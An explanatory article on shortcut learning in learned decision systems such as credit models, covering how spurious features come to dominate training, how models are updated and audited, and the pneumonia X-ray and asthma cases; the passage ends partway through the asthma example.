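# Learned shortcuts in decision systems that are updated with new data

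## Written rules, learned rules and the ways a model is updated

A decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about cases, such as whether to grant a loan or flag a benefit claim for review. Some systems apply written rules, which change only when people edit them. Others apply a learned model, a decision rule whose numerical settings, called parameters, come from fitting a formula to past examples. Learned models often predict better than written rules, but they can come to depend on a correlation that held in the past examples and fails later. Because their owners refit them as new examples arrive, the correlations behind a decision can also change without anyone choosing to change them. Both the reliance on correlations that may fail and the unchosen changes make such a system hard to check from outside.

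### One lender, two kinds of rule

Suppose a lender has for years used a single written rule: refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. A clerk can apply it by hand, and an applicant with debts at 43% can see why they were refused. But the rule is crude. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit, drew up its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) in discussion with banks. It points out that rigid yes-or-no rules miss circumstances that would have shown whether an applicant could repay.

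The lender therefore builds a learned model from 10,000 past loans. Each loan has features, which are properties a model can use to predict, and a label, which is the recorded outcome to predict. Here the features are the debt ratio and whether the application came in at night, and the label is default or repayment. Suppose 300 of the 2,500 borrowers who applied at night defaulted (12%), as did 300 of the 7,500 who applied during the day (4%). The night rate was higher because a marketing campaign, since ended, ran late in the evening and drew people whose finances were worse than their debt ratios showed.

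Fitting starts from a formula with adjustable parameters. A common choice in credit is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With the debt ratio left out for a moment, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w × night))

where p is the predicted risk of default, "night" is 1 for a night-time application and 0 for any other, b is a constant and w is the weight on the hour.

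The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. In logistic regression, the loss on one loan is −ln(p) if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if the borrower repaid, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a less confident one. Developers look for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all the loans, and gradient descent is a standard way to find them. The computer works out which direction to move each parameter to lower the average loss, moves it a small step in that direction, and repeats.

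Suppose the model starts with w at zero and predicts the overall default rate, 6%, for every loan. It then predicts 150 defaults among the night-time loans, but 300 were recorded. The slope of the average loss with respect to w is the predicted number minus the recorded number, divided by the total number of loans: (150 − 300) / 10,000 = −0.015. The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the loss, and the update increases w. The updates stop once the predictions match the recorded default rates of 12% by night and 4% by day. By then w is about 1.19, which multiplies the odds of default by 3.3, and the average loss has fallen from 0.227 to 0.218.

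The model learned to rate people who apply at night as a bad risk because the hour of application was a column in the table, and putting weight on it reduced the loss. Adding the debt ratio back to the formula changes the weights, but the hour keeps a positive weight as long as night-time borrowers default more often than daytime borrowers with the same debts. If a person had written a rule against night-time applicants, someone might have asked them for a reason.

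Lenders usually combine the two kinds of rule. In an example from FinRegLab, a lender approves every applicant with a credit score of 700 or more, refuses those below 600 and looks further into the rest. These cut-offs are written rules applied to a score from a learned model. A learned model can be as familiar as logistic regression, which has long been widely used in credit and whose weights come from data, just as a neural network's do.

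### Core features and shortcuts

Once the campaign is over, night-time applicants resemble everyone else and default at 4%, but the fitted model still predicts that 12% will default. If the lender's written cut-off is a predicted risk of 10%, the model that uses only the hour leads the lender to reject all of the next 1,000 night-time applicants, about 960 of whom would have repaid.

The hour is in this case a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Many researchers use the term "spurious feature" for the same thing. A core feature is one whose link to the label holds wherever the system will be used, and the debt ratio is the lender's best candidate. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give the distinction a formal statement. During training, a spurious feature carries information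 about the label that the core feature lacks; during deployment it carries none. For the lender this means that

P(default | debts, hour) ≠ P(default | debts) in the 10,000 past loans,

while the two sides are equal among the people who apply after the campaign. The definition is all or nothing. An actual correlation may merely weaken, and then it is a matter of judgement when to start calling the feature a shortcut.

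The usual way of testing a model does not reveal the problem. Developers set aside a random part of the past data, fit the model to the rest and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. If the lender sets aside 2,000 loans, about 500 of them will be night-time loans from the campaign, with a default rate near 12%, and the model will look well calibrated. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location rather than shape. Location and shape fit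 the training pictures equally well, so nothing in those pictures could have favoured shape.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case that is closer to the lender's. A model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify very accurately which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that the hospital placed in the picture, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others. The hospital served as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, as the hour does for predicting the outcome in the loan data.

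A feature that does not cause the outcome can still be a core feature rather than a shortcut. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships goods before collecting payment. Customers who ordered at night defaulted at a rate of 1.97%, against an average of 0.94%. The hour is one of several features in their logistic regression, along with others such as device type and spelling mistakes in the email address. The shop used this kind of information, together with a credit score, to screen out customers with a predicted default rate above 10%. Ordering at night does not cause default, but the researchers interpret the hour as a sign of character, particularly self-control. If they are right, the link should outlast any marketing campaign, and the hour is a core feature for that shop.

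The difference between the shop and the invented lender is therefore stability. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) likewise explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that spurious correlations are so called because they "tend to change" when the data shift. They also note that the average training loss takes no account of which features are spurious, so a model trained to minimise it will pick up any correlated feature that is easy enough to learn. A default table cannot show whether a link is stable, since a stable link and a temporary one can produce the same percentages. Berg and colleagues found similar predictive power when they tested their results on held-out purchases, but those purchases came from the same shop. They add that if many lenders start to use such traces, customers may change their habits, and a correlation that was stable before lenders acted on it could become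 unstable.

### How a model is updated

An update is any change to a model in use, whether by retraining from scratch or by further training on new data. Suppose that the lender learns the outcome of 1,000 more loans every month. It has five options:

- **Frozen model.** The lender changes nothing, and the weights stay as they were on the day of release.
- **Retraining from scratch on all data.** After one month the lender discards the old weights and fits new ones to all 11,000 loans.
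- **Retraining on a recent window.** The lender again starts afresh, but on the latest 10,000 loans only, so the oldest 1,000 drop out.
- **Further training on new data.** The lender keeps the current weights and continues gradient descent from there on the 1,000 new loans. Engineers call starting from existing weights a warm start.
- **Updating after every case.** Each time a loan is repaid or goes bad, the weights move by a small step. This is online learning in the strict sense.

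The way a model is updated determines how long a finished campaign keeps influencing its decisions. Updates are also limited by how quickly labels arrive. At the German furniture shop, an unpaid bill was recorded as a default about three and a half months after the order, so even a model updated after every case would have been learning about defaults from orders that old.

American banks usually do not use the last option on the list for lending, although describing a system as "self-learning" suggests it. FinRegLab reports that banks develop their underwriting models offline. A model stays static until developers launch an update by hand, which gives staff a chance to see what has changed in the newer data and to validate the revised version. Models that update dynamically are "not widely used by banks" for these decisions, because of concerns that the risks cannot be managed. This evidence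 comes from large, closely supervised banks, so it is weak evidence about other lenders.

Medicine is stricter still. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with a machine-learning component. According to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, such devices are generally locked once on the market, with controlled validation before any change. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's regulator does not allow a device to keep learning while in use. Locked devices can still be updated. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a diagnostic tool for a scarring disease of the lungs. Its developers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised in advance,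 and the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original.

Consumer internet services update their models much more often. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, analysed 3,000 automated training pipelines at Google, which produced over 450,000 models in four months for products such as advertising, video recommendations and maps. Most pipelines trained about one model a day, though 1.12% updated their models more than a hundred times a day. Training on a rolling window of recent data was common, and only 173 pipelines used warm starts. Roughly 80% of the trained models never went into use. At that pace, software does much of the approving that people do in a bank, and about half the pipelines had automatic checks that blocked a release if the data contained errors or the model scored too low.

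Some large-scale systems continue training on new data where retraining from scratch would be expensive. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025) describes Google advertising models that first train on many months of records, typically with 64 to 256 specialised chips, and then only on new data as it arrives, with one to four chips.

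Teams seem to choose how often to retrain based more on convenience than on statistics. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), researchers interviewed engineers who run such models in several industries. The engineers retrained at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months, and none reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. Retraining took one team three to four hours, so the team started each run when the previous one finished. Some models also needed approval from across the organisation before release. A "self-learning" system is therefore often a series of frozen models, each of which passed some check before replacing the last.

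### What an auditor may see

An audit is a check of a system against a stated standard by someone other than its maker. The standard might be a minimum accuracy, or a limit on how far refusal rates may differ between men and women. How much the auditor can establish depends on what the maker hands over, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels:

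| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would show at the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries of the auditor's choice | The same application scores worse at 2 a.m. than at 2 p.m. |
| Grey-box | Some internal information | Perhaps the exact probability behind a refusal |
| White-box | The whole model, including its parameters | The weight on the hour |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | The night-time defaults date from the campaign |

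Only the access in the last row would let an auditor of the lender tell a shortcut from a stable correlation. Queries would show that the hour matters, and the weights would show how much, but the auditor would need the loan records and the marketing calendar to find out why. The levels do not nest neatly, since an auditor can have every parameter of a model and still not see the data behind it. Definitions also vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access, so an audit report should list what the auditor received.

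*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries give direct evidence about the system, can cover situations that have not yet arisen, and still work after developers change the model's design, provided that the inputs and outputs keep their form. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that queries are useful, but they object that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. An auditor who never thought to vary the hour would miss the lender's problem. Fuller access is hard to get, and *Access Denied* (2025) notes that third-party auditors can rarely get the broad view of a system and its organisation that the most comprehensive audits require.

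## How a shortcut comes to dominate during training

A learned model can rely on one feature and neglect a more useful one. The lender's model used the hour of application because it carried information that the debt ratio lacked, but some shortcuts dominate even when the core feature predicts the label just as well, or even perfectly. Gradient descent learns some features sooner than others, and what it learns first affects how much it learns later. Most of the theory concerns neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units called neurons, but part of it also applies to logistic regression.

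Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs where they had brightened the dogs and darkened the cats. The network classified every altered photograph correctly, including those held back for testing. On unaltered test photographs its accuracy was 43.2%, worse than guessing. It had learned to go by brightness, even though the training pictures still showed whiskers and the shapes of the animals.

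### Gradient starvation

Shortcuts come to dominate through what Tachet des Combes and colleagues called gradient starvation. Once a quickly learned feature classifies most examples correctly, those examples almost stop influencing the weights, which leaves little signal for learning other features.

The effect is visible in the logistic loss. Write the label y as +1 or −1, and let f be the model's score for an example, positive if the model favours +1. The margin is m = y × f, which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. In these terms the loss on one example is

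loss = ln(1 + e^−m)

and the size of its slope is

pull = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The pull measures how strongly the example moves the weights at the next step. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, about a seventy-fifth of the starting value. The reduction applies to every weight in the model, including weights on features unrelated to the correct answer.

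Take 1,000 training examples and a core feature that is right on all of them. A shortcut is right on 950 of the examples, which form the majority group, and wrong on the other 50, the minority group. Suppose the model learns the shortcut first. The shortcut then adds some amount to the margin of each majority example and takes the same amount from each minority example:

| Amount the shortcut adds or takes away | Pull of a majority example | Pull of a minority example | Total pull towards the core feature |
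|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 292 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 157 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95 |

On its own, the shortcut stops growing at 2.94, or ln(950/50), where the 950 weak pulls towards it balance the 50 strong pulls away from it. The core feature now receives less than a fifth of its original pull, and half of that comes from the 50 minority examples. With no minority examples, the shortcut would keep growing. By the time it added 5 to every margin, the total pull towards the core feature would be below 7. The cats and dogs training set had no minority examples, since brightness was right on every picture.

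Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a network can learn the rarer of two features. Suppose every example of a class contains feature A, a fraction r of them also contains feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Each feature is then conclusive evidence. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. An input that contains only B then receives a probability of at most

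1 / (1 + (δ / (1 − δ))^r)

If the required probability is 99.99%, the limit is 72% when B occurs in 10% of the examples and 52%, barely better than chance, when B occurs in 1% of them. B gains weight only from examples that contain it, and A already accounts for those. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer whose starting weights already separate the two classes, which is a strong assumption.

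Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of the first feature in the training data and z₂ the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

so that strengthening one feature leaves the network with a weaker response to the other. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples. Their proof is for networks so wide that their internal features barely change during training, a simplification that theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime.

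They also showed that a small change in the data can set off starvation. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two classes of points in a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, opening a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network separated them by horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods all failed to restore the curved boundary.

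Gradient starvation is not always harmful. A network that ignores weaker features may generalise better if the leading feature stays linked to the label, because some of the weaker features will be noise.

### Predictivity and availability

Starvation explains what happens once a feature is ahead, but it doesn't explain how that feature got ahead. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that determine which feature does. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, measured as the probability that the feature alone gives the right answer. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. A feature is more available if it is larger in scale, appears in many places at once, or takes less computation to recover. They add that the notion of strength in *Gradient Starvation* mixes the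 two properties.

To vary predictivity and scale independently, Hermann and colleagues built inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut had a predictivity of 0.9 or less but could be many times larger in scale. Because the shortcut carries information, some reliance on it is correct. The researchers therefore compared each network with a Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible given the statistics of the data. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the scale of the core feature, the networks showed a clear bias, and deeper networks showed more.

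Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments. A single hidden layer of nonlinear neurons was enough to produce a bias, and Hermann and colleagues derived a matching result for very wide two-layer networks. Let a be a feature's scale and μ a number that rises with its predictivity. In a linear network, scale does not affect the network's relative sensitivity to the two features. A network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to μ of 1.28 and 0.84, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.5 times the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so it gives the direction of the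 bias but not its size.

Their test on photographs used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99, varied the background's, and trained a standard 18-layer image network at each setting. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test pictures where bird and background agreed and fell steeply where they conflicted. The optimal classifier was far less sensitive to the change. For example, if the background is right 95% of the time and the two cues err independently, the bird is about five times as likely as the background to be right when they conflict, so the best rule always follows the bird.

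Hermann and colleagues then changed the background's availability without changing how well it predicted the label. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour. This is good evidence that availability has an effect separate from predictivity. The networks minimised squared error rather than the logistic loss, so the bias cannot depend on the shape of the logistic curve.

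Part of this has an older name, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones. For instance, a network learns a feature with a linear relation to the label before one that it must first compute from several inputs. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that this describes only the beginning of training and does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later, or why a model would rely on one linear feature rather than another.

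### The preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues built a dataset in which a model can predict every label without using the shortcut. Each label is +1 or −1, and one column, the core feature, always equals it. The shortcut column holds +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label's 90% of the time. The other 298 columns are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 of these examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model fitted the training data perfectly, with a loss of about one billionth, but its test accuracy was below 40% after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

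Their explanation begins when a model classifies every training example correctly. The model can then keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up its weights. Earlier mathematical work had shown that, as this happens, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

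A shortcut can make those weights smaller. Suppose 990 of 1,000 examples belong to the majority and 10 to the minority, and there are 1,000 columns of noise:

- **Core feature only.** A weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1, and the sum of squares is 1.
- **Shortcut plus noise.** A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the majority a margin of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares. It leaves the 10 minority examples at −1. Each of them has its own random pattern in the noise columns, and tiny weights matched to those patterns lift all ten to a margin of 1 for about 0.04 more.

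The noise weights also slightly change the model's outputs on the other examples, and correcting for that may raise the second total to about 0.2, still far below 1. The max-margin solution therefore uses the shortcut for most examples and memorises the exceptions. The memorised patterns don't help on new minority examples, so the model follows the shortcut and gets them wrong.

The general theorem in Puli and colleagues involves the same factors. If the minority group is small enough, there are enough noise columns, and the shortcut's scale is large enough, then with high probability the shortcut contributes more to the score than the perfect core feature does. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The result covers ordinary logistic regression and holds even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, which practitioners usually consider safe.

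This seems to contradict the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased. However, Hermann and colleagues used inputs that contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise with which to memorise exceptions. Real tables of applicants have many nearly irrelevant columns. Analysts also routinely rescale every column to the same spread, which is a partial defence because it removes the advantage of a column that runs from −10 to +10. Rescaling does not help if the shortcut appears in many columns. A linear model can use a hundred copies of a ±1 column as easily as one ±10 column, and in lending data many columns can reflect a single fact, such as where an applicant lives.

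The margin account is a rival to gradient starvation because the starvation proof does not apply here. The proof requires the examples to overlap only slightly in their features, and Puli and colleagues show that their linear data violate this requirement. Starvation also describes a different failure, in which the training signal for the core feature fades. In the linear experiment, the minority examples kept influencing the model's updates until it had fitted them, but it used noise to do so.

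Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed a penalty on the squared score, meant to keep one feature from blocking the learning of another. The penalty also stops the model from relying on the shortcut in the linear data, where their theory does not apply. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the penalty discouraging very large margins, which pushes all margins towards the same value. In their linear data, when there are fewer columns than examples, only the core feature can give every example exactly the same margin. The penalty also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, meaning accuracy on the group of pictures where the model does worst, from 70.8% to 80.5%, averaged over two runs. This result supports the margin explanation, but both theories give a reason to use the penalty, so it cannot show which theory is right.

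Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the preference for large margins is not the only cause. They study linear networks on data that fall into clusters, where the clusters that share the shortcut hold most of the examples. In their analysis a wide network's output is a sum of independent components, each of which the network learns at its own speed. When the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, components that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, and the error along such a component shrinks as

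e^(−η × λ × t)

where η is the step size, λ the eigenvalue and t the time. The shortcut therefore comes first.

It also keeps more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the data is

π‖μ‖ / (V + π‖μ‖²)

where ‖μ‖ is the distance of the cluster's centre from the origin and V is the average spread of the data within clusters. Take ‖μ‖ = 1 and compare a cluster with 45% of the data with one that has 5%. If V is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of about 6.5. If V is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, and the difference almost disappears. Imbalance leads to a lasting preference for the shortcut only when the examples within each cluster differ enough from one another.

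These weights come from minimising squared error, which does not reward ever larger margins. Lim and colleagues also prove that as the penalty on scores becomes very strong, the balance between features under the logistic loss approaches the balance under squared error, which still favours the shortcut in their data.

Both sides can be right about their own data, because the data differ in whether some feature determines the label. In Puli and colleagues' set-up, the core column equals the label exactly, so a linear model that minimises squared error would also select that column alone, provided there are fewer columns than examples. In clustered data with real spread, no linear combination reproduces every label exactly, and the fit favours the groups with the most examples. Hair colour in a photograph determines whether the person is blond, but nothing on a loan application determines whether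 the borrower will default. Most decision systems are closer to the loan example, so the assumptions of Lim and colleagues match them better.

### A proof for one small network

The accounts so far simplify the network by making it linear or freezing its internal features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the training of both layers of a nonlinear network, from random starting weights to final accuracy.

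Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

y = −x₁ × x₂

The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. Knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the label, which is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of minority examples. The remaining numbers are random. The core feature always predicts the label, but the network has to combine two inputs to compute it, while it can read the shortcut directly from one.

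The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples rather than from all of them. Every batch is new, so the network never sees the same batch twice and cannot lower its loss by memorising noise, as the linear model did. The proof divides training into phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each neuron has a weight on the shortcut and an output weight that carries its result to the final score. By the end of the phase the two have the same sign in every neuron, so all the neurons push the score in the direction of x₃.
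- **Phase Ib** is also brief. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. Growth in the XOR direction follows a similar rule, but from a head start smaller by a factor of about √d. Nothing suppresses the XOR feature yet. By the end of the phase the network's answer on nearly every input is simply x₃.
- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority examples have a large positive margin and minority examples a negative margin of about the same size. Growth of the shortcut slows as the majority's pull fades. The pull towards XOR shrinks exponentially with the margin, so the core feature hardly develops.

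Phase II is much the same effect as in the table above, now derived for a network that learns its own features. The main result, Theorem 3.2, gives the accuracy at the end. With high probability,

accuracy on the majority group ≥ 1 − d^−C

accuracy on the minority group ≤ d^−C

for a large constant C. As the inputs get longer, the first tends to 1 and the second to 0. The network goes wrong on almost every minority input although the data contain a perfect rule. A shortage of examples is not the reason. Without the shortcut, about the same number would have been enough for such a network to learn XOR.

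The theorem requires a correlation so strong that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, which means the minority's share of the data must shrink towards zero as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this assumption only for Phase II. Their analysis of Phase I also holds for a fixed λ, so their result that the shortcut leads early is more general than their result that it dominates permanently.

For a minority share that stays constant, they offer simulations and an idealised calculation. The shortcut's growth now has a balance point, at a margin of

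γ* = ln((1 − λ) / λ)

For λ = 0.05 this is 2.94, the value at which the shortcut stopped in the table. In the simulations, with inputs of 100 numbers and a large enough λ, the shortcut's weights rose past their balance point and then fell back. Several neurons then began to learn XOR around step 500. With larger minority shares, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

The calculation follows a single neuron and gives the time at which the core feature overtakes the shortcut:

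time = ln(√γ* / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*)

where w₀ is the neuron's initial weight on the core feature. With w₀ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.05, the formula gives about 370 steps if the minority share is 5%, 1,200 steps if it is 1% and 8,100 steps if it is 0.1%. Whether a network outgrows a shortcut may thus depend on how long its developers keep training, and the necessary time rises steeply as exceptions become rare. These figures are illustrative, because a full network has many neurons that affect one another, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the proof for that case open.

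The network kept the shortcut even after it learned the core feature. In the simulations, one set of neurons responded to XOR while a separate set still responded to x₃. A model can therefore reach high accuracy on both groups of examples and still contain neurons that respond to the shortcut, and later training could strengthen them again.

### The effect of batch size

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about SGD. It borrows a model from biology in which successful strategies spread through a population. Each training example is a player with two possible strategies, which are to steer the weights mainly towards the part of the network that handles the core feature or towards the part that handles the shortcut. A player's payoff is the fall in its own loss after an update. Strategies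 with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch at random.

This game has two stable outcomes, one in which every example follows the core strategy and one in which every example follows the shortcut strategy. Li and colleagues prove that the training method determines which one the population reaches. If every step uses the whole training set, the population ends up with the shortcut. If each step uses a small random batch, it ends up with the core feature, provided that the core strategy has the higher payoff once everyone adopts it. This is probably because a small batch sometimes consists almost entirely of examples that follow the core strategy, so the strategy earns its full payoff within that batch even while it is rare in the population.

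One experiment used handwritten digits in two colours, where the colour matched the label 90% of the time. The examples' gradients still separated by colour after training on the full set at once, but by digit after training in batches of 128. Training in batches raised accuracy only slightly, from 97.10% to 98.06%. The test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so these figures give little indication of how either network would perform if that link no longer held.

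The result looks like the opposite of the XOR theorem, in which SGD favours the shortcut. Batch size probably explains much of the difference. The XOR proof requires batches considerably larger than d, and the simulations used 5,000 examples per batch for inputs of 100 numbers. Averaging over so many examples removes most of the randomness that helps the core strategy in the game. The game also assumes that the network already has separate core and shortcut parts, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar start with random weights. Li and colleagues found some evidence of separate parts in a layer of 32 neurons, where three carried the information about the digit and one carried the information about colour.

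Puli and colleagues also found that settings of this kind matter. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the step size and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Their explanation is that large steps make training unstable, which keeps margins from growing. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit of small batches to chance differences between batches. Both explanations imply that two developers with the same data and type of network can end up with models that rely on a shortcut to very different degrees.

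### Tabular data and tree models

Loan, benefit and hiring data are noisier than the data in all these set-ups. The XOR model has no errors in its labels, and in the linear example of Puli and colleagues one column gives the answer exactly. In lending, some borrowers with low debts default because they fall ill, and some with high debts repay. An example that contradicts the shortcut may therefore be due to chance, which makes it harder for a model to separate misleading features from useful ones. The theories also deal mostly with one core feature and one shortcut, while an application form may contain dozens of each, with many features in between.

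The larger gap is that none of the proofs above applies to decision trees, which have no weights for gradient descent to adjust. Many decision systems that work with tables use these trees, usually hundreds of them together. The training algorithm builds each tree by splitting the cases on one column at a time, for example into applicants with debts above and below 40% of income. At each step, it picks the split that most improves the tree's predictions.

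The argument about small weights does not apply to trees, because the scale of a column is irrelevant to a tree. A cut at 40% and a cut at 0.40 separate the same applicants. Repetition can still matter. A random forest chooses each split from a random selection of columns, so a shortcut will be available more often if many columns contain traces of it.

Decision trees that split on one column at a time should also have difficulty with XOR. Splitting on x₁ or x₂ alone leaves both labels equally common on each side, so the first split will use the shortcut. Within each half, the tree still has to split on x₁ or x₂ without any immediate benefit before the other becomes useful.

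Gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another, comes closer to the theory. With the logistic loss, it fits each new tree to the gaps between the labels and the probabilities predicted so far. The sizes of these gaps are the pulls in the table above, so examples have little influence on later trees once the early trees assign a high probability to the correct label. This suggests that something like gradient starvation would occur, but that is an inference from how the method works, and experiments would be needed to measure how strong the effect is on real lending data.

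## How shortcuts are found and how far they can be removed

A random sample of the past data does not reveal shortcuts, so people have had to find them in other ways. Two of the best-known cases involve pneumonia. In one, researchers tested a model at a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. In the other, the project team could read a model's rules, and one made no medical sense.

### The hospital in the X-ray

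The X-ray case that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

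A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems together, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Within its own hospitals it also did worse than the combined figure suggests, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined figure includes comparisons between hospitals, and there it helps to know where an X-ray came from. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and counts pairs from the same hospital as ties, has an AUC of

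0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86

without using any information about the lungs.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the researchers drew new sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut was stronger, and the network scored higher on new X-rays from the two systems (0.899) but lower on those from Indiana (0.641).

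A separate network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It used the metal token mentioned earlier, but covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Networks could also distinguish Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department, which used scanners from a different manufacturer and stored its pictures with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the pictures by hand.

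The Indiana data contained just 39 pneumonia cases, so the true value behind the 0.815 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The experiment with altered rates is stronger evidence because only the prevalence at each site changed.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

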